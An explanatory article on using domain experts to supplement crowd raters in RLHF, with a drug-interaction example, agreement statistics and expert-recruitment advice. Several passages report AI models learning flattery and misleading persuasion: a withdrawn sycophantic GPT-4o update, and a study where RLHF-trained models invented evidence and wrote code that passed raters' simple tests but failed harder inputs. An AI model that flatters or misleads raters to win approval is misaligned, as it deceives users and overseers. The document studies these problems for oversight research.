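# Expert review of AI outputs as a supplement to crowd preference data

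## How people rate AI outputs, and why the rater's expertise matters

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to judge which outputs are good. Some are paid online workers, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both are crowd raters, meaning nobody has checked whether they know the subject they are rating. Their choices make up preference data, the records of which of two or more outputs a rater liked better.

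In expert review, domain experts rate AI outputs in fields where they have verified training or work experience. A pharmacist might judge answers about medicines, and a tax lawyer might judge answers about inheritance. Expert review supplements crowd ratings rather than replacing them, because experts are scarce and non-experts can also tell when an answer is rude, muddled or off topic.

### From ratings to a released model

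The usual way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it in four steps. First, raters rank different outputs. If several people have rated the same output, the developer then merges their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly, but a rater's mistakes still affect training.

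Most often the rater makes a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two outputs is better. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, about 73% of raters pick A, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88% do. Training the reward model means finding scores that fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so if 73% of raters pick a wrong answer over the right one, a reward model that fits the data well will score the wrong answer about a point higher.

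People judge the model again before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, lists the checks a new version went through at the time: tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with internal experts, and a trial on a small number of users. In the trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side votes and usage patterns. The internal experts were experienced model designers whose expertise was in how the model should behave, not in fields such as medicine or law.

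### One question about two medicines

Suppose a user writes: "I take simvastatin for my cholesterol and I've just been given clarithromycin for a chest infection. Can I take both?"

The model drafts two answers. The first is warm and direct. It says yes, both are common medicines, and advises taking them a few hours apart and finishing the antibiotic. In the second, the model says it can't see the user's full list of medicines but thinks these two should not be taken together, and that the user should ring the pharmacist or prescriber before the first dose.

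The first answer is dangerous. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood. This raises the risk of muscle damage, including a rare and sometimes fatal breakdown of muscle that can harm the kidneys. If the patient must have clarithromycin, the simvastatin has to stop until the course ends. Spacing the doses by a few hours doesn't solve the problem, though it sounds like a pharmacist's tip, because simvastatin levels return to normal only gradually after the antibiotic stops. New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2014), counted 14 reports since 2000 of patients who took simvastatin with a drug of this type. All 14 patients died, seven of them from the reaction.

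Most people don't know what clarithromycin does to a liver enzyme, so a crowd rater choosing between the answers will probably judge them by the writing, and the first answer reads better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about the answer and that the rating task captures it. The developer will therefore read this rater's preference about the writing as a preference about the advice.

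In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 AI answers to real patients' questions, then showed a selection to 300 lay participants alongside answers from doctors. The participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow them. The model was old, but the study tested how readers judge answers.

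A newer survey had more favourable results for lay raters. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers, five of them wrong. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, and a confident tone made little difference. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants judged each wrong answer accurate. About 77% rejected the bad advice on heartburn, but only 42% rejected the bad advice on chest pain. The survey was exploratory, and Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers right or wrong themselves, without a clinician. The results suggest that lay raters catch errors that common knowledge covers, which mostly excludes drug interactions.

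The reward model can make things worse on its own, because the second answer hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. Accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. All five models also favoured a blunt wrong answer over a hedged wrong one, when they should prefer the hedged one. An older study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found the same bias in reward scores, which averaged 4.03 for plain statements and −1.86 for hedged ones. Work reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also found that an identical answer scores higher with a high confidence rating appended.

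Training then multiplies whatever gap the reward model has learned. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose that before this training, the model gives the dangerous answer 30% of the time and the safe one 70%, and the dangerous answer's reward is one point higher. The dangerous answer's share rises to 54% with β at 1, 76% with β at 2, and about 90% with β at 3. The model could already give both answers about simvastatin, so training on the ratings changed how often it gave each one without teaching it anything false.

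The same mathematics implies that the shift is tiny if the model almost never produces the dangerous answer to begin with. A current model would very probably get this well-known pair of drugs right. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a 2026 review, reports strong performance on common interactions but failures on rare ones and on guidelines newer than the training data. Crowd raters are least likely to notice errors in those cases.

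Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that it does, with approval rising by 9.4% on one question-answering task while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the experiment cut its reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the text the model saw. They reran one setting with the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Models therefore seem to learn persuasion mainly when they have no way to answer correctly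 or when the rater cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

The last step is the release decision. The trial users who ask about clarithromycin get a friendly yes and click thumbs-up before any muscle pain starts. Unless one of the fixed tests happens to cover the interaction, every number the developer looks at will have improved.

### What an expert adds

Not every rating needs an expert. Coyne's paper explains that raters sometimes stand in for the company and apply its rules to new cases, sometimes have a say because they represent the public, and sometimes supply evidence about a fact. In the last role, they need some basis for knowing the fact. A representative sample should judge whether people find an answer too chatty, and a pharmacist in that sample has one vote like everyone else. Whether simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin is a question for raters with relevant knowledge.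 Coyne recommends splitting the rating task along these lines instead of asking everyone for one overall verdict. *Whose Gold?* (2026) observes that reward-model training uses labels item by item, so the choice of rater matters for each output.

On questions that need an expert, the expert first contributes knowledge of the situation in which someone will use the answer. A pharmacist who reads the question about simvastatin immediately considers things the user didn't mention, such as whether the user is over 65 or has poor kidney function, both of which raise the risk according to Medsafe. The pharmacist also considers whether the user has already taken the first tablet, and whether the statin is really simvastatin. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service lets patients continue rosuvastatin or fluvastatin with clarithromycin, so an answer that warned everyone against combining any statin with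 clarithromycin would also be wrong, but a rater who had memorised only one fact about statins would approve it.

Expertise also includes knowing the profession's written and unwritten standards. For example, the UK regulator's *Simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions* lists clarithromycin among the drugs that prescribers must not combine with simvastatin, and the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients to mention clarithromycin to their doctor or pharmacist. The unwritten standards are harder to identify. They include how blunt a warning should be when the reader is likely to panic and stop all their tablets, and which of nine true side effects an answer should leave out so that the one that matters stands out. Practitioners learn these standards from other practitioners, and a rater who has only the guideline will miss them.

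Accountability means that a named person answers for the judgment. In China, hospital rules make pharmacists the primary reviewers of prescriptions, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, so somebody is responsible when a bad prescription gets through. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of AI in drug safety, cites the view that chatbots lack this accountability however fluent they are. Anonymous raters lack it too. When a label turns out to be wrong, the developer can't ask the rater why, and the rater faces no consequences.

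A credential alone shows only that a rater knows a profession's standards, mainly the written ones as they stood when the rater last studied them. It doesn't show that the rater understands the context in which people use the AI. A pharmacist who has spent twenty years in a hospital may have little idea what people type into a phone at midnight. A credential also doesn't make raters accountable for their ratings. Licensed pharmacists are answerable for their patients, but if they rate answers under a worker number on a labelling platform, they are answerable to nobody for those ratings. A developer that reports "licensed pharmacists rated the answers" has therefore shown knowledge of standards, but not of context, and has not shown accountability. To get both, it has to choose people who do the relevant work now, attach their names to their verdicts and record their reasons.

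### Too many outputs, and outputs that are too hard

Expert review is part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on difficulty, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Expert review is relevant to both volume and difficulty, which call for different approaches.

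A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each answer can review 96 in an eight-hour day without a break, so ten thousand would take more than a hundred days. Choosing which answers experts see, or using their verdicts to correct cheaper ratings, gets more out of each hour of their time. AI may also help raters directly. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an AI fact-checker meant to bring ordinary raters up to expert level, and perhaps later to improve experts' own ratings. The speaker worries most that raters will trust the fact-checker too much or too little.

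Expert review is harder when experts are no longer sure they are right. Bowman and colleagues study this problem using a setup called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model judge the result. In real use, there may be nobody who knows enough to judge it. Every method of stretching expert time assumes that the expert's verdict is worth copying, so a developer should check that it is before copying it at scale.

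### Measuring agreement between raters

One partial check is to have two or more raters judge the same outputs and see whether they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which they do. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students compare pairs of chatbot responses, and two students gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs.

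Raters agree on some outputs by luck, though, and they do so more often when most outputs get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pa for the observed agreement and Pc for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pa − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two pharmacists who each pass 80 of the same 100 answers and who agree on 80 of them:

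| | Second pharmacist passes | Second pharmacist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist passes | 70 | 10 |
| First pharmacist fails | 10 | 10 |

If each had passed 80% at random, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table shows why such a respectable-looking 80% earns such a modest score. Each pharmacist failed 20 answers, and they have only ten of those in common. If the purpose of the review is to find dangerous answers, that is a poor result. (The students' 59% came to a kappa of 0.40, in a version that counts opposite choices as worse than a choice against "no preference".)

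Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very common. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the ratings fell in the same category. This will happen often in reviews of AI outputs, since most answers from a good model are fine. Statisticians have criticised Cohen's way of estimating chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* discusses a popular alternative. Most readers need only ask for the percentage agreement, the kappa and the table of counts.

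The usual statistic for scores, such as marks out of ten, is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than differences between the people scoring them. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* sets out a common rule of thumb, in which a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent.

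The intraclass correlation coefficient has more than one form, and the choice of form can change how closely raters appear to agree. Suppose one pharmacist scores three answers 4, 6 and 8, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 4 and 6. The consistency form ignores the constant difference and equals 1, while the absolute-agreement form counts it and equals 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, because a gap between them is a sign that some raters are systematically harsher than others. That harshness may not matter for ranking answers, but it matters a good deal if an answer needs a 5 to pass.

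None of these agreement figures measures whether the raters are right. Two crowd raters who both prefer the friendly answer that says yes about clarithromycin agree completely, even though they chose the less safe answer. Pharmacists who disagree about whether the safer answer is too vague may each have a point. Dsouza and Kovatchev warn that kappa cannot show what kind of disagreement lies behind it. Someone has to read the raters' reasons to find that out.

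## What experts and crowds each catch in the same outputs

The fairest way to find out what expert review adds is to give experts and crowd raters the same outputs, ask them the same question, and check their answers against something independent of both groups' opinions. Most studies leave out at least one of these steps, usually the check. Without that check, researchers can measure how often the groups disagree but can't tell which group was right.

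### When both groups compare the same answers

Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref in 2024 as part of their work on which comparisons to send to people and which to AI. This public dataset holds 10,461 pairwise comparisons of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair, so anyone can test whether the choice of rater matters.

Anik Jha ran that test in *Whose Gold?*. When two raters of the same kind disagree, their group has no clear verdict, so Jha used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On 23.6% of these the groups reached different verdicts, counting a tie as a verdict, and on 9.2% they picked opposite winners. (Across the whole collection, the share of opposite winners runs from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst settles the splits.)

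The ranking of the six models was nevertheless the same whichever group's verdicts Jha used. The differences between the groups mostly cancelled out, so switching groups moved each model's win rate by less than three percentage points. The ranking also held partly by luck, since two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would have swapped places. If models are spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance that at least one changes position is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty. When a developer compares two similarly close versions of one model, the choice of raters could decide which version wins.

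The 9.2% is not the crowd's error rate, partly because MultiPref's experts were annotators who had passed a screening, and its creators describe them as expert crowdworkers. These experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a 2026 study, had practising US physicians compare AI answers to clinical questions in their own specialties, and they agreed with each other about 74% to 77% of the time. The two studies may treat ties differently, so the comparison is rough, but "expert" clearly covers people of very different reliability.

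Some of the reversals will also be due to chance. Suppose the two groups were equally good, and every rater picked the better answer 80% of the time. Two raters would both pick the better answer on 64% of comparisons and both pick the worse one on 4%. Among comparisons where each pair agreed internally, the two pairs would pick opposite winners about 11% of the time, which is more than the 9.2% Jha found. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so we can't compare one pair of experts with another to estimate how much of the 9.2% is due to chance.

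Jha's other dataset gives reason to suspect that luck plays a large part. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of crowd workers, yet they disagreed about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

Jha also ran three language models as automated judges, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The two groups therefore probably do differ, if only in how consistently they answer. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences from crowd-made training data, but couldn't test this. A developer who reports that an automated judge "agrees with humans" should specify whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

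### When professionals mark the errors

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier, with the advantage that anyone who reads both languages can check whether a translation error is real.

WMT, the annual machine translation competition, used crowd workers to score Chinese-to-English translations in 2020. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave professional translators the same texts and asked them to mark each error and its severity. The crowd had ranked one human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

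The professionals were using a different method as well as different knowledge, so this result alone doesn't show that expertise made the difference. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6. These are some of their average scores for English to German:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
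|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Third human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd and the professionals both put the same human translation first and the same machine system last. But the crowd's scores all fell within half a point of each other, and it placed the best machine system above one of the human translators. The professionals saw a gap of more than a point between the best human translation and the best machine system. Their scores were more precise because each passage got three professional scores and only one crowd score, although averaging over 1,418 passages should remove most of the extra noise in the crowd's scores.

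For a release decision, the narrow range of crowd scores matters more than the crowd's occasional ranking mistakes. If crowd raters give every version of a model about 5 out of 6, a serious drop in accuracy can look like a rounding difference.

Translation researchers have continued to rely on professionals. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators and linguists marked the errors that the researchers then used to test automated judges. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled professionals found 90% of the errors WMT's assessors had marked, while the assessors found only 21% of the errors the professionals had marked. The two groups followed different procedures, so better instructions may explain part of the gap.

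In the same work, the professionals found only 65% of the errors marked in another set of human annotations, and that set included 52% of the errors the professionals marked. Some of the unmatched marks may not be real errors, but it would be unwise to assume that an output has no errors because an expert found none.

Automated judges are further behind at locating errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best ones at WMT in 2025 scored 9–13% and human annotators scored 47%, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false ones. Even the human score is not high. Raters often agree that a sentence is bad but disagree about which words are at fault.

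### Doctors, lawyers and lay readers

Medicine is closer to the cases that worry AI developers, but the evidence is weaker. Shekar and colleagues found that lay participants trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. They also asked participants whether each answer was valid. Participants said yes to 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They noticed some difference between good and bad AI answers, but using their votes as a filter would have removed 19% of the doctors' answers and only 13% of the low-accuracy AI ones.

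In that study, an answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four physicians replied "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When three of the four later rated doctors' answers too, they scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other physicians who didn't know who had written each answer found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the lay participants' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect the physicians' bias against AI. Expert reviews should hide the source of each answer from the experts.

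In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the same 90 answers. Three chatbots had written the answers to questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them.

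The two groups answered different questions. Physicians scored accuracy, completeness and harm, while lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. A lay reader who finds three answers equally easy to follow hasn't missed anything. There was also little to miss, since the physicians reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any of the chatbots. For ChatGPT, lay readers tended to find an answer harder to understand when physicians rated it more accurate and complete, so a developer who optimised for one group's scores alone could make the answers worse for the other.

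*Objection Overruled!* (2024) tested how willing lay people were to act on legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. Simpler language can't explain this, because the model's advice scored as harder to read. The study mentions that lawyers often hedge, give both sides and warn against certainty, which may have counted against them. But the comparison rests on lay judgments alone, so it doesn't show whether the model's advice was better.

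### Wrong answers that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used questions with known answers, so it could measure how often people approve wrong answers without having to decide who is right. On questions about a long passage, raters accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers before it went through RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. For computer programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

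These raters were not careless or obviously unqualified. Many who judged the reading questions described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, but they had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and ten minutes for a program.

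The wrong answers passed the kinds of checks people make in that time. In the reading task, the trained model supported its wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, raters typically ran a few simple tests they had written. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these and still fail on harder inputs. These programs were also harder to read, so raters depended even more on the tests.

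As Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued on ICLR Blogposts, flaws in the training setup may have produced much of this persuasiveness. Their objection matters for estimating how often ordinary training produces such outputs, but it matters less here because the raters did approve them. The experiment didn't compare raters of different skill, so it can't show how much a specialist would have helped. It suggests, though, that a specialist who gets three minutes per answer is likely to miss things too.

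Raters may not improve with practice unless somebody tells them when they are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong adviser 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. The participants were taking advice rather than rating it, but crowd raters and experts have the same difficulty if they never hear whether their ratings were correct.

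### What crowd raters know

Crowd raters are the authority on whether they understood an answer and whether it dealt with what they wanted to know. Even an accurate answer is not good enough if they have to ask a second question to find out what to do next.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users of similar services to write criteria for judging AI answers. Five language models did the same task. Everyone wrote criteria after reading the user's request, then added to or revised them after seeing three answers. The dietitians wrote criteria such as that a recommended cereal should contain less than 20% of the daily limit for added sugar. One lay user wanted every ingredient listed, and others wanted examples of suitable foods or a short definition of the disease.

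The average number of criteria on some nutrition topics shows how the groups differed before and after they saw the answers:

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 before, 2.0 after | none | 1.2 before, 0.2 after |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 before, 0.6 after | none before, 0.4 after | none |
| Visual layout | none before, 1.4 after | 1.8 before, 1.6 after | 0.4 before, 0.2 after |
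| Being understandable | none before, 4.2 after | 0.6 before, 1.8 after | 1.2 before, 0.4 after |

The first row is the study's best argument for expert review. Lay users wrote nothing about diet safety, even after reading the answers. A dietitian who saw an answer recommending paleo diets and carb cycling added a criterion to exclude both. Automated criteria did not reliably cover what lay users missed. For instance, one model-written criterion required an answer to explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. The models had minimal instructions, though, and newer ones with better prompts might do better.

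The last row is more surprising. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users put more emphasis on clarity, and in maths the lay users wrote more criteria about it. In nutrition, however, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many as the lay users after seeing the answers. That makes sense, since dietitians explain diets to patients all day. But they can only predict whether a reader will understand, so the result doesn't mean they can replace patients. The study had only twenty human participants, and someone who writes a criterion about safety may still miss an unsafe answer.

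On subjects that need some background but no professional training, crowds sometimes agree closely with an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one expert relabelled 120 items from a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% where it had split. For work of this kind, paying an expert to relabel items on which the crowd is unanimous would mostly be a waste.

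Whether crowd judgments can replace expert review depends on the subject. People who read social media can usually recognise an attack on immigrants, but a crowd can agree unanimously on a wrong answer about a drug interaction.

Experts also have trouble with hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a small text-labelling test in which experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. Crowd workers agreed with each other substantially less than the experts did. The test used only 20 texts, so the exact figures may not hold up.

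Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found that experts judged emotional support more reliably than crowd workers did. They had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person tried to comfort another. Experts agreed with each other moderately well, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58, and a language model agreed with them about as closely.

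Agreement was highest on things a rater could point to in the text, such as practical advice, and lower on whether the speaker had shown understanding. Both the crowd workers and the experts here were onlookers, and people rather than AI wrote the messages. If a crowd rater is the person who needed comforting, an expert's view of good technique doesn't override that person's report that the message didn't help.

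### Testing both groups with planted faults

None of these studies tested whether experts' or crowds' warnings better predicted failures in real use. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, covered in a later section, is a single case with no control group. A developer can partly find out what experts would add for its own product by planting faults in outputs and checking which ones each group catches.

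To compare what experts and crowds catch, researchers can take 100 answers that specialists have checked and put one fault into each of 40. Someone with domain knowledge who won't take part in the review should write the faults, and a second specialist should confirm that each one could mislead or harm a user. Past complaints are a good source of faults. One answer might tell the user to take simvastatin and clarithromycin a few hours apart, and another might leave out a step or bury the main warning under jargon. If all the faults are technical, the experts will do better because of how the test was designed. The faulty answers also have to read as smoothly as the clean ones, or raters will notice the editing instead of the error.

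Both groups should see the same 100 answers in random order, with the same instructions and time limit. Nobody should tell them how many faults there are. Raters flag any answer that a user shouldn't receive and write down why, and a flag counts as a catch only if the reason matches the planted fault. Without that rule, a rater who flagged 40 answers at random would be credited with 16 catches on average. If several people in a group see each answer, the developer should decide beforehand how many must flag it.

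Suppose the crowd catches 14 of the 40 faults, the experts catch 30, and the two groups together catch 33. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented:

| | Experts catch it | Experts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd catches it | 11 | 3 |
| Crowd misses it | 19 | 7 |

The experts catch 19 faults that the crowd misses. If each expert review costs $25, reviewing all 100 answers costs $2,500, or about $132 for each additional fault caught. The crowd also catches three faults that the experts miss, and these are worth examining. If all three are answers that a patient couldn't follow, for example, the developer knows to keep asking the crowd about clarity. Both groups miss seven faults, which shows how much can get through even with expert review.

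Forty faults are enough to show that these experts are better than this crowd at catching faults. If the groups were equally good, a split as uneven as 19 to 3 would happen less than once in a thousand tests. But forty faults are too few to measure the experts' catch rate precisely. They caught 75% in the test, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

Some of the 19 extra catches may come from a second look rather than from expertise, the same problem as in MultiPref. To find out, the developer can give the answers to a second crowd of the same size. If the second crowd finds five faults that the first missed, a second look accounts for about five of the extra catches and expertise for roughly the other 14.

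False alarms also matter. Suppose the experts flag 6 of the 60 clean answers and the crowd flags 12. Someone should read those flags before dismissing them, because the experts may have found real faults that nobody planted. The developer should also record how serious each fault is, because an expert panel can have a 90% catch rate and still fail if it finds nine rounding errors but misses one fatal drug interaction.

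The $132 figure should not go into a budget, because 40% of the test answers are faulty and real outputs from a good model are much better than that. The cost of each added catch is

price per review / (share of outputs with a fault × share of faults that only the experts catch)

In the test, expert review costs $25 / (0.40 × 0.475), or about $132, per fault caught. If 1% of real outputs have a fault and the experts do equally well, the cost rises to $25 / (0.01 × 0.475), or about $5,263. That may be cheap for a fault that could kill someone, but it is expensive for a clumsy explanation, and it is a strong reason not to send experts a random sample of all outputs.

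Planted faults also include only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn about production failures, a developer can have both groups review a sample of real outputs before release, save their flags, and compare them with the failures that users report later. But a responsible developer will fix the dangerous behaviour that experts flag, so it will never show up as a failure, and the better the experts are, the less evidence of their skill the production records will contain.

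## Recruiting experts, what they cost and what they need to judge well

Production records can't prove that a reviewer is good, so a developer has to assess reviewers when it hires them and keep checking while they work. Job titles are a poor guide. Mercor, which supplies contract workers to AI developers, calls the people it wants "experts" in its job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Applicants need a Mac and either a current or recent master's course, or a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two or three years' experience.

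### Choosing reviewers and checking them

The developer should begin by writing down the expertise that the task needs, including field, specialty, jurisdiction and recent practice. For the question about simvastatin and clarithromycin, "pharmacist" is too broad. If the users are British patients typing at home, the reviewer should be a community pharmacist on the UK register who has dealt with patients in the past two years or so. A product that answers the same question in ten countries may need ten descriptions.

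Recent practice is worth checking separately because some people who take this work may lack it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report on the better-paid end of the work, describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A recent graduate may know the current clinical guideline perfectly but have no experience with patients who ignore it.

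The developer should then check the person's credentials by looking them up on the professional register, where there is one, and asking for evidence of recent work. If a platform has already done this, the developer should ask what it accepted as proof. Prolific, a British data-work platform, advertises for lawyers with verifiable professional experience, such as barristers, in-house counsel and paralegals with significant legal experience. An experienced paralegal may be the best person to review an answer about court forms, but the developer shouldn't then report that barristers reviewed it.

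For *LEXRUBRIC*, a test of AI answers to Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) hired only people who had passed the national legal qualification exam. Some were practising lawyers and others were PhD students, so the exam guaranteed legal knowledge but not experience with clients.

Candidates should then review sample outputs. Prolific sends lawyers a test of 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Suppose strong candidates catch 75% of faults and weak ones catch 50%. At five minutes an answer, a 15-minute test has room for three faulty answers. If the pass mark is two, 84% of the strong candidates pass, but so do half of the weak ones. With twenty faulty answers and a pass mark of 13, 90% of the strong candidates pass and only 13% of the weak ones. The test also needs some sound answers, or a candidate could pass by flagging everything.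 With ten sound answers added, the full test takes two and a half hours and costs $375 per candidate at $150 an hour.

Those who pass still need training on shared examples, because two good pharmacists may disagree about what the developer wants. Chen and colleagues had their lawyers agree on standards for eight recurring situations, such as a user who leaves out an important fact, an answer that depends on the jurisdiction, and an urgent procedural risk, before anyone wrote criteria for a particular question. New reviewers can judge the same ten or twenty outputs separately, compare their reasons, and revise the written standard wherever they read it differently.

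Finally, reviewers need rechecking, since people get tired and guidelines change. If one output in twenty is a hidden test with a known answer, a reviewer who judges 100 outputs a week will complete about twenty tests a month. The developer should tell reviewers which tests they got wrong, since they may not improve otherwise.

### Staff, a panel or contractors

A developer can employ its experts, keep a panel of outside professionals who come back regularly, or hire contractors for each project.

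| | Independence | Continuity | Knowledge of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed staff | Weak, since the developer controls their careers | Strong | Strong, though they may get used to its faults |
| Standing panel | Fairly good if members earn their living elsewhere | Good if the same people return | Grows with each round |
| Hired contractors | Mixed, since they have no career at the company but it can drop them at any time | Weak | Weak, and it leaves when they do |

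For most developers, a standing panel is the best source of verdicts that might delay a release. An expert on staff can run the panel and explain the product to its members without voting. Contractors are useful for reviewing large numbers of outputs if they pass the same tests.

Outside professionals aren't necessarily neutral either. One expert in a study of a university chatbot wanted to take part partly so they could recommend the tool to colleagues more credibly. Another said they were the most sceptical person in many meetings about AI. A panel made up only of experts like the first would be too favourable to the tool, and developers who choose their own panels will be tempted to pick such experts.

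### Twelve weeks with a team building a chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the building of a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the three-person team building it from June to August 2025. The domain experts were mostly consultants at the university's teaching centre, whose job was to give instructors this kind of advice.

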